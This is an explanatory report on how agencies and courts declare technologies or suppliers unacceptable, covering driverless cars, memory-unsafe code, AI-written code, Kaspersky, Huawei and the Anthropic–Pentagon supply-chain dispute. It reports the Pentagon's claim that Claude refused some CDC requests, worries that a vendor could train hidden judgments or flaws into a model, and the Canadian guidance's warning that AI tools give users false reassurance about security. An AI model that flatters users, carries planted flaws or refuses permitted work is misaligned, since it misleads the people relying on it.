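If Waymo's cars really do have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, keeping them off the road could hurt people. Passengers who took a human-driven car instead would face more than five times the risk of an injury crash. Judge Smith raised a similar objection to the ban on asbestos brakes.

This argument barely applies to the 737 MAX. U.S. airlines had only 74 of them, and most passengers could switch to another airliner that was at least as safe. The usual substitute for a driverless car is a human driver, so a halt makes travel more dangerous if the car drives more safely than the person.

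Waymo's figure is limited because it averages the company's whole operation. A car can be excellent on ordinary streets and still be dangerous at a closed freeway lane, where people may be working on foot. Those workers gain nothing from the crashes that Waymo avoids elsewhere. The figure also covers injuries, not deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles is too few to measure a fatal crash rate with any precision. A fleet that runs the same software can also make the same mistake many times, as the three cars on Highway 101 did. A regulator that waited for the injury statistics to get worse would act only after somebody had been hit.

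Both sides of this argument can accept a narrow restriction more easily than a full suspension. Waymo can still carry many of the same passengers on city streets, so only some will end up with a human driver. How much this matters also depends on how long the restriction lasts. The DMV will keep it in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

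## How do cyber security agencies declare a software practice unacceptable?

When cyber security agencies decide that a way of writing software is too dangerous, they mostly publish advice. They know the most about software flaws, but they usually can't order a company to fix them. California could suspend Cruise's permits, but companies don't need a permit to sell most kinds of software.

On 16 October 2024, according to Inside Privacy, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named ten practices as "exceptionally risky" in *Product Security Bad Practices*, particularly in software for critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. CISA protects the networks of the civilian federal government and advises private companies. The agencies used the same words for nearly all ten practices, calling them "dangerous" and saying they significantly raise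 the risk to national security, the economy and public health. They also wrote that the document "imposes no requirement" to avoid any of them.

The first item on the list is starting a new product in a "memory-unsafe" programming language, such as C or C++. The list also includes shipping products with default passwords or with flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

### What a memory-unsafe language allows

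Suppose a program written in C sets aside ten spaces in memory for a user's name. If the user types fifteen letters, the program may copy all fifteen, because C doesn't check that they fit. The last five letters overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which could be the setting that records whether the user is an administrator, or the location of the instructions the computer will run next. An attacker who picks those letters carefully can take over the machine. Programmers call the reserved space a buffer and this mistake a buffer overflow.

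A program can also read past the end of the data it was meant to read. CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), co-written by agencies from five countries, compares this to asking for item 11 from a list of 10 and getting something from another list. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014, which Bloomberg's *US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages* (2025) covers, worked this way. An attacker sent a web server a short message, overstated its length and asked for it back. To reach the stated length, the server also sent whatever came next in its memory, which sometimes included passwords.

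Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Python check these requests, or reject the faulty program before it runs, but they don't prevent every kind of mistake. Another practice on the list, which is possible in any language, is pasting a user's text straight into a database command. This lets someone type a command of their own into the box for their name.

### Two-thirds of reported flaws

CISA attributed two-thirds of reported vulnerabilities in memory-unsafe languages to memory errors. The roadmaps document gives the figures behind such claims. Memory errors made up about 70% of vulnerabilities both in Microsoft's products from 2006 to 2018 and in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser. They accounted for 32 of 34 serious bugs in one analysis of Mozilla's software. Google's security researchers found that they made up 67% of the flaws that attackers exploited in 2021 before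 a fix existed.

These figures measure what causes flaws in a few very large products, mostly browsers and operating systems, not how likely a hospital is to come to harm because its software is written in C. A share can also mislead, because if a company fixed all its other bugs, memory errors would make up 100% of those left even though the product had become safer.

Evidence from switching programming languages is more convincing. Google has been writing more and more of Android, its phone operating system, in Rust. Memory flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, The Hacker News (2025) reported, and Google found about a thousand times fewer per line in Rust than in its C and C++ code. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory flaws fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. Google is reporting on its own work, and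 the Rust code is newer and may do different jobs from the older code, but it's hard to see how that could account for a thousandfold difference.

### Why the alternatives matter

CISA and the FBI called it dangerous to begin a new product in a memory-unsafe language such as C where "readily available" safer languages would do the job. Their condemnation therefore doesn't cover C code written where no good alternative exists, even if it has the same flaws. British regulators also had substitutes available when they banned 2-naphthylamine and raw lead glazes.

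The agencies also had reason to distrust milder measures. Software companies have spent decades training programmers, testing code with random inputs and isolating risky parts of a program from the rest. The roadmaps document describes each as useful but imperfect. Even the most experienced developers make memory errors, and attackers keep finding ways around the defences.

Rewriting an old product is much more expensive than choosing a language for a new one, so the agencies asked less of existing products. The maker should publish a "memory safety roadmap", a plan for removing memory errors from the most exposed code first, such as the parts that handle network traffic or encryption. Products whose support would end before 2030 needed no roadmap. HSE likewise set a stricter benchmark for new nuclear stations than for old ones. In June 2025 CISA and the National Security Agency published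 a further guide to making the change, in which they accepted that unsafe languages sometimes "remain practical necessities", according to ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*

CISA and the FBI revised *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) on 17 January 2025, after receiving 78 public comments. The revised list has thirteen practices and more exceptions than before. The agencies still want products to ask users for a second proof of identity besides a password, but not on a medical device in an emergency room if the delay could hurt a patient. The revision also narrowed one item to open-source components with "critical" flaws, meaning those that score at least 9.0 on a standard ten-point scale. This score is the closest the list comes to a numerical limit, but it rates a flaw's severity, so a regulator could not use it to calculate anyone's yearly chance of harm.

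### After the roadmap deadline

In the original list, the agencies called it dangerous for an existing product to have no published roadmap by 1 January 2026. In the revision, they removed the date from the description of the dangerous practice and put it in their recommendations, as "by the end of 2025". Read literally, the revised wording meant that a company without a roadmap was already doing something dangerous in January 2025, a year before the agencies wanted the roadmap finished.

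The deadline passed without legal consequences. Some companies have posted reports on their own progress, but CISA does not verify them and appears not to have published how many companies met the deadline. In August 2026, CISA was still asking software makers to eliminate whole classes of flaws and to publish roadmaps for the rest. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, judged that too many software makers had moved too slowly.

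CISA's August review found that 41.5% of the entries in its catalogue of exploited flaws belonged to "stubborn" types, which have been among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. The review also revived a harsher term, "unforgivable", which MITRE, a research organisation that maintains the standard lists of software flaws, used in 2007 for flaws that were well documented and trivial to exploit. By that standard, three of today's ten most common types were already unforgivable almost twenty years ago. CISA blamed this on the culture of software companies rather than technical difficulty.

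CISA has also had fewer people to make this case. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described the agency in October as still recovering from major job cuts. According to *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026), Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who ran its campaign for safer software and helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign a voluntary pledge, have left and started their own organisation.

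The guidance may still have had an effect. A large customer can demand a roadmap before it signs a contract, and that would leave little public trace. But Google's work on Android began years before the list, so the success of that work isn't evidence that the list had an effect.

### Orders with legal force

CISA can give binding orders only to civilian federal agencies. Under a 2014 law, it may issue an emergency directive when a known or suspected flaw or attack poses a substantial threat to an agency's security. On 13 December 2020, it told agencies to disconnect Orion, a network-monitoring product from SolarWinds, immediately and to report back by noon the next day. Hackers had hidden malicious code in Orion's updates. CISA gave no probability, but wrote that the attack posed an "unacceptable risk" to the agencies because attackers were already using the flaw, they were likely to get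 into government systems, and the damage would be grave.

CISA can also start with a mild directive. On 19 January 2024 it ordered agencies to apply temporary fixes to Ivanti's remote-access products. Attackers found ways around the fixes, and on 31 January CISA gave agencies until the end of 2 February to disconnect the products. Agencies could reconnect them after wiping and updating them. The FAA and California's DMV also took their stronger measures after an earlier remedy had apparently failed. CISA also uses directives for slower work. In June 2026 an official described one under which agencies would plan first against the most devastating attacks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says*).

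These directives do not stop SolarWinds or Ivanti from selling to other customers, but Britain and the European Union have passed laws that apply to sellers.

| Measure | Who must comply | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and FBI list of bad practices | Nobody | Published October 2024 | None |
| CISA emergency directive | Federal civilian agencies | At once, with deadlines as short as a day | No fine |
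| British ban on default passwords | Makers, importers and distributors of consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network | 29 April 2024 | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and distributors of most connected hardware and software | Reporting duties from 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

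Britain bans shared and easily guessed factory passwords under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations. A device such as a doorbell camera must either have its own unique password or make the user choose one, and the maker may not use easily guessed patterns such as sequential numbers. The danger was well known by 2022, because in 2016 criminals had used a list of about sixty factory passwords to take over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers, which they then used to knock websites offline. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the ban and can order a company to recall a device or stop selling it, without having to show that the device would have hurt anyone.

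CISA and the FBI also condemned default passwords, but only as "dangerous". The practice is therefore illegal in a doorbell sold in Britain but not in the software of an American power station. Default passwords are easy to ban because an inspector can check for them in minutes and a maker can remove them cheaply. A ban on C would be far harder to enforce and would cover much of the world's existing software.

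The Cyber Resilience Act covers far more products and does not forbid any programming language. Makers must assess a product's security risks, design it to limit them, and sell it without known exploitable flaws. They must document all this before the product goes on sale, so the burden of proof is on them. Since September 2026 they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Once the main duties apply, national authorities will be able to order a product off the market. They may also act against a product that meets every requirement if it still presents a significant security risk.

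All these measures concern what a product contains or how its maker built it, whereas bans on named suppliers depend on who the maker is.

### Britain's warning about AI-generated code

On 24 March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's adviser on cyber security, published a blog post that said AI-generated code currently presents "intolerable risks" for many organisations. The post, by Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, was titled "Vibe check: AI may replace SaaS (but not for a while)". SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers rent over the internet. "Vibe" refers to "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI tool write it.

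The post was mainly a forecast about the software business. Shares in software companies had fallen sharply in February because investors feared that customers would replace rented products with AI-written ones. The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks* reports that the NCSC cited anecdotes of developers doing this within hours, and expected more organisations to build software that was "bespoke enough". A company that replaces rented software with its own takes over the supplier's job of looking after security, perhaps without noticing.

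ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* reports several reasons for the NCSC's concern. People with little technical experience often produced code that was unreliable, hard to maintain or critically flawed. Experienced programmers tended to find the AI's work far below their own standards, and their managers worried about its quality too. Yet Chismon also saw "glimpses of a new paradigm" in which AI lets experienced developers get much more done, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*.

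The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke at a security conference in San Francisco the same day. NCSC research had found that the number of defects per line of code had hardly changed, while the amount of code in systems doubled every 42 months. At that rate, the number of defects grows about sevenfold in ten years. So even if AI tools wrote code as well as people do, they could increase the number of defects by producing more code.

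### The proposed safeguards

Chismon wanted AI tools to write secure code by default. He also wanted their makers to be able to show where a model came from, so that buyers could trust that nobody had trained it to insert flaws. He suggested using AI to review all code, whoever wrote it, and to do work that programmers often skip, such as writing tests and documentation.

The NCSC's other proposals assume that some of the code will be bad anyway. It wanted "deterministic" controls, meaning fixed rules in ordinary software, so that nobody would have to rely on one AI to restrain another. For example, a company can list the web addresses that a program may contact and block all others. A malicious program then can't send customer records to an address not on the list. Hosting platforms could apply such limits to everything they run.

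Chismon also thought AI could improve older software by strengthening programs that nobody maintains any more, or by rewriting their critical parts in a memory-safe language. If that works, it would remove much of the expense that led CISA to ask only for roadmaps. But the NCSC admitted that "no one yet knows exactly what we need to introduce" to make the future safer.

### How bad is AI-written code?

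Researchers had found many security flaws in AI-generated code before the NCSC's warning. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues at New York University gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, 89 programming tasks in which security mistakes were likely. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. In 2025 the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 tasks and found flaws in 45% of the results. Both teams chose tasks that invite mistakes, so flaws should be less common in ordinary code, and the models they tested are now old.

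A survey and individual cases suggest that the flaws reach real users. In a late 2025 survey by Aikido, which sells security tools, one in five security chiefs reported a major incident caused by AI-generated code, and 69% of security staff and developers said they had found serious vulnerabilities in such code, according to ITPro. ICAEW's *Cyber* (2026), from the British accountants' body, describes a security loophole in a website whose owner said he had written none of its code. In *The VibeSec Reckoning*, Drew-Lopez and Edeokoh describe trying to turn a non-programmer's AI-built prototype into a working product at the consultancy Thoughtworks, but finding serious problems that kept it out of use.

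These findings are decent evidence that people should not run AI-written code without checking it. They are weaker evidence that the code is worse than what it replaces, because none includes a matching figure for human programmers. Horne called manually produced software "consistently vulnerable". The comparison matters, as it does with driverless cars, because refusing the AI's version may leave a company less safe if its alternative is an old program full of memory errors. In November 2026, the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit their old weaknesses.

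The comparison looks different for an employee who can't program. Without AI, that person would have written no software, and the company would probably have kept renting a product from a supplier with its own security staff.

### What the NCSC meant by "intolerable"

The NCSC seems to use "intolerable" to mean more risk than many organisations would choose to take on at present. It did not apply a measured limit, and the press accounts of the post give no probability, stated harm or point at which the risk would become tolerable. HSE calls a risk intolerable when no ordinary benefit could justify it, but the NCSC expected the benefits of AI-written code to drive its adoption, at a pace that would depend partly on each organisation's tolerance for risk. An organisation with less to lose, or with better controls, could reasonably accept the risk.

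The word works as a warning to buyers, and a security manager could quote it when refusing to approve a colleague's home-made payroll system. But the NCSC did not ask organisations to stop. It addressed the post largely to security professionals, and told them that if they "don't lean in from the start", the technology would develop without them, as cloud computing arguably had in its early years. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber pros must grasp the vibe coding nettle, says NCSC chief*, Horne's message was that there is a narrow window in which to develop safeguards. Most of the post's practical content is about how to build the tools and the platforms that run their output. This suggests the NCSC was mainly trying to influence the design of a technology it expected to spread regardless.

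That is a sensible aim for an agency that can't ban anything, and early advice is easier to follow than late advice. CISA and the FBI used "dangerous" in a similar way, but they applied it to particular practices that a company could recognise and drop. The NCSC applied its stronger word to a whole way of producing code, without saying which organisations or uses it meant. Readers who know HSE's definition could take the post for a call to prohibit AI-written code, while others could decide from the enthusiasm in the rest of the post that the word means very little.

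Seven months later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) avoided the problem by placing the risks on a spectrum. A prototype that handles no sensitive data is at the low end, while a login system, or anything that supports critical infrastructure, needs much more review and testing. The paper also warns that AI tools tend to agree with their users, so a programmer who asks whether the code is secure may get false reassurance. This guidance gives an organisation more to act on than the word "intolerable" does.

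The Cyber Resilience Act will apply to AI-written products as it does to any others, but only if somebody puts them on the market. It generally doesn't cover programs that companies write for their own use, the kind the NCSC expected to multiply. A company may still face a penalty under data-protection law if such a program leaks customers' records.

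## How do governments declare a supplier a security risk, and can courts check them?

A government may exclude a supplier without finding anything wrong with its products. American agencies removed Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2017 because of what the Russian state might do with it. In 2026 the Pentagon used a law written with companies like Kaspersky in mind against Anthropic, an American AI developer, after a dispute about how the armed forces could use its model.

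Spies and saboteurs would want compromised equipment to work perfectly until they needed it, so years of good service reassure a security official much less than they would an aviation regulator. Security officials ask what harm the product could do if someone turned it against its users, and whether a foreign government could force the supplier to help. If they judge the risk serious enough, they may act before any incident.

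Some of a government's evidence may be secret, which makes it hard for the company to reply and for the public to judge. American judges usually defer to the government on security risks, far more than they did to the EPA over asbestos, but they have required some procedure. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to give up wind farms near a naval site. The court held that the government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but did not review whether the wind farms were a threat.

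### Kaspersky

Antivirus software has to read almost every file on a computer and may send suspicious ones to its maker for analysis, so access to it would be useful to a spy. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies 90 days to begin removing Kaspersky's products. It cited ties between company officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that could compel the company to help. The department also thought Russia might exploit the software without Kaspersky's cooperation, so the company could not resolve the concern by proving it was honest.

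Weeks later, newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find secret American files on a home computer. Kaspersky said its software had picked up the files while looking for malware and that it had deleted them, but outsiders could not determine what had happened.

Congress then passed a law banning federal use of Kaspersky's products. Kaspersky sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in 2018 because it saw the law as a way to protect government computers. Congress did not have to prove that the company had done anything wrong.

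Private customers could still buy the software until July 2024, when a Commerce Department ban on new sales took effect. The department also stopped updates that September, and antivirus software soon loses most of its value without them. Kaspersky had offered to let outsiders check its products, but the department decided that only a ban would be enough. The company complained that the decision rested on "theoretical concerns". That was largely true, but the legal test concerned possible harm.

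### Huawei in Britain

Britain at first treated the Chinese company Huawei as a risk it could manage. From 2010, engineers at a Huawei-funded centre in Banbury examined the company's telecoms equipment under official supervision. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious flaws in Huawei's engineering, but the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

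In January 2020 the UK government labelled Huawei a "high risk vendor" but did not ban it completely. It barred the company from the core of 5G networks and from sensitive sites, and capped its share of the rest at 35%. A complete ban would have left operators depending mainly on Nokia and Ericsson, and relying on so few suppliers was also a risk.

In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and that Britain could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, told Parliament that the January and July decisions together would delay 5G by two to three years and cost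 up to £2 billion.

This explanation was that Britain had become less able to check the equipment, and it would hold even if neither Huawei nor China had become more hostile since January. But politics probably mattered too, since the United States had lobbied for a ban and dozens of Conservative MPs had rebelled over the issue in March. The technical argument also explains the ban on new equipment better than the removal of equipment Huawei had built before the sanctions.

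### The American communications list

The FCC first published its Covered List in March 2021. It named five Chinese companies, including Huawei, and the FCC added Kaspersky a year later. At first, listing mainly meant that telecoms companies could not spend certain federal subsidies on the listed equipment. In November 2022 the FCC also stopped approving new models from the listed equipment makers.

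More recent additions cover whole classes of product. The FCC added foreign-made drones and their main components in December 2025, and foreign-made routers, power inverters and robotic devices in 2026. The router listing applies to routers made in allied countries as well as in China. Officials can now list a product by arguing that foreign production is dangerous, without making a case against a particular company.

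Two Chinese camera makers, Hikvision and Dahua, challenged the FCC in the D.C. Circuit. In 2024 the judges upheld the companies' place on the list because Congress had effectively put them there, and would not review whether the cameras were dangerous. They did review the scope of the restriction, which applied to cameras used for certain purposes, including guarding "critical infrastructure", and found the FCC's definition of that phrase too broad.

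### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's AI model Claude in 2024. It cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. These details come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

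In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose but would not let a supplier set the limits.

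On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would treat Claude as dangerous by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps as indispensable by using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to comply.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave some, such as the Department of War, six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation on social media and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal findings under two laws on 3 March.

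| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| Warning to the company | None required beforehand | Notice and 30 days to reply, unless the need is urgent |
| Less intrusive measures | Must not be reasonably available | Must not be reasonably available |
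| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Agencies had rarely used either law. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) notes that the Senate committee behind section 4713 gave Kaspersky and the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE as examples. Anthropic knew of only one public use of the wider act, against a Swiss company with links to Russia.

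### The two sides' arguments

The Pentagon argued that commanders must be able to rely on their software in a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He later testified that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to the company's limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The government's lawyers pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025.

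They also argued that Anthropic could secretly train its "moral and policy judgments" into a model before delivering it. This is the hardest of the government's arguments to dismiss, because developers do shape how their models behave and nobody can test a model in every situation where it will be used. A new contract would not remove the risk either. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought the company could not expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

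Anthropic replied that it had no such veto in practice, because once the department had installed Claude on its classified systems, the company could not see how anyone used it, alter it or switch it off. The company's limits on use existed only in the contract. The department and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it. As for the incidents, the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the operation.

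Anthropic also argued that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms. The department had known about the limits for more than a year and planned to keep using Claude for up to six months after declaring an emergency. If it no longer trusted Anthropic, it could have ended the contract in the usual way, and Amodei had offered to help with the handover.

The two sides disagreed about whether the Pentagon could use a law against sabotage to punish or exclude a supplier whose terms it disliked. Neither disputed that it may choose its suppliers. An early Lawfare analysis accepted that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's point of view, but argued that the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

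### What the courts decided

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the wider bans, but left the department free to change suppliers by lawful means. The government had retreated from Hegseth's announcement before she ruled. Government lawyers told her that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

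Lin could not rule on section 4713 because only the D.C. Circuit hears challenges under it. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges agreed that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they described it as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). They also did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". The order decided only who should bear the risk of a mistake until the court ruled on whether the designation was lawful.

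On 27 August, Lin gave her final ruling on section 3252. By then the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic. The memo linked the growing risk partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech, had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and had not shown the kind of risk the law describes. The record did not list the less intrusive measures the department had considered.

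She also found that officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, in sensitive settings. This is strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic was a hostile saboteur, but weaker evidence against the narrower worry about reliability, since a customer can want a product and still worry about the seller's conditions.

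After the ruling, Michael said on 3 September that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). That was correct, because Lin's ruling left the section 4713 designation in place.

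On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). They also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

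The majority's reading of "manipulate" and "deny" was central to the decision. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to include skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to include declining to allow something. Read this way, neither word requires a bad motive, so the decision depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at people who subvert technology by deception, not at a contractor that openly and honestly enforced its terms.

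The wording partly supports each side. "Manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often interpret a general word by the words around it, which favours Henderson. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, so it may not have meant to require malice for the others. The examples before Congress fit Henderson's reading better. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

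The majority's reading could affect many other suppliers, because software companies routinely limit how customers may use their products. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned that the government could use the law to coerce companies during contract negotiations. Supporters of the ruling can answer that few of those limits matter in combat. They can also point out that the department must still find a significant risk and rule out milder measures, though how well this protects suppliers depends on how willing judges are to examine the department's findings.

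For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, while Lin's decision against the other designation remains in effect. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

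### Does naming a threat create the power to act?

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde proposed a general account of such decisions, which they called securitisation, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A leader declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as the state. If the relevant audience accepts this, the leader can take measures that would otherwise break the rules. The declaration is only an attempt at securitisation until the audience accepts it. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde deliberately leave aside whether the threat is real.

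The Anthropic case closely fits the first part of this account. Hegseth announced the designation before his department had written its findings, then cited urgency to avoid giving the company notice and 30 days to reply. But the audience was divided, with two appeals judges accepting the department's judgement and Lin calling it an "empty invocation of national security".

Huawei fits the theory less well. British ministers called the company "high risk" in January 2020 but still let it supply part of the network. They excluded it after a change in American sanctions, and did not formally designate it under a new telecoms security law until October 2022, by which time operators had been planning its removal for two years. Politicians had been describing Huawei as a threat long before then, and a defender of the theory could cite those statements. But some official warns of danger before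 almost any ban, so counting such warnings as support makes the theory very hard to disprove.

Naming a product on the FCC's list changes its legal position, but little about the process is exceptional. One agency sends a determination and another publishes it. Buzan and his colleagues allowed for this, arguing that when a type of threat persists, governments build permanent institutions to deal with it and no longer have to argue for urgency each time. That may help explain how a list of five companies grew to include nearly every new foreign-made home router.

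The theory helps least in deciding which designations are justified. Officials called both Kaspersky and Anthropic security risks, but Russian law could force Kaspersky to help a hostile intelligence service, and its software had continuing access to customers' computers. Anthropic was an American company that could not access the models it had already delivered. The remaining argument against it was about how it might train its next model.

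## Do accidents and public fear move the line more than risk estimates do?

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash, and Congress tightened American drug law after thalidomide caused birth defects. In both cases, a disaster led to action that calculations and warnings had not. Since the late 1960s, engineers and psychologists have tried to find out why people reject some risks and accept larger ones.

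### Reading preferences from accident records

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at UCLA, looked for the answer in statistics. He assumed that decades of trial and error had brought the risks and benefits of familiar technologies into a balance that society accepted, so accident records would reveal what people were willing to tolerate. He plotted the risk of death from various activities against rough estimates of their benefit in dollars, and suggested that:

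- people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones
- the acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so a technology with twice the benefit may carry eight times the risk
- the death rate from disease serves as a psychological yardstick for other risks.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated Starr's analysis on the same data and got different curves. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify about 3.5 times the risk. For involuntary activities, it rose with roughly the sixth power, so doubling the benefit would justify about 64 times the risk. The two curves also crossed, so no single ratio, such as 1,000, could describe the gap between them.

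Starr had only four data points for involuntary risks: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so he placed that point arbitrarily. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100. They did not dispute that choice and control affect what risks people accept. HSE also protects a plant's neighbours more strictly than its workers, by a factor of ten.

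A more basic problem is that accident records show what people put up with, which may differ from what they would have chosen with better information or more power. HSE's limit for workers has the same weakness.

### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues reported the results of a questionnaire about 30 activities and technologies, answered by 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Some participants rated the risks and others the benefits, giving the lowest item a score of 10 and scoring the rest in proportion. Everyone then said how much safer each item would have to become, or how much riskier it could be, for its risk to be just acceptable.

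The participants wanted lower risks in half of their judgements and found the present level acceptable in only 40%, so they did not think society had already found the right balance. Perceived risks had little connection with perceived benefits. The risks they would accept rose with benefit, though the correlations were only 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups.

Participants also rated each item on nine scales, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether science understands it and whether it kills many people at once. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation. The researchers later called one "dread", which covers risks that seem catastrophic, fatal and hard to control. The other, "unknown risk", covers dangers that are new, delayed or poorly understood.

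*Rating the Risks*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, compared how experts and ordinary people rated the risks of 30 activities and technologies. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each one caused in a year, while ordinary people's ratings followed it only moderately. Members of the League of Women Voters and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30, but members of a local business club ranked it eighth and the experts ranked it much lower.

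Ordinary people seemed to focus on the worst possible year. Nearly 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous for nuclear power, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official American study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2 million to 1 against it in a given year. The official figure left out later cancers, so the estimates are not quite comparable, but the gap is too wide for that omission to explain all of it.

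People also misjudge more ordinary dangers. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones.

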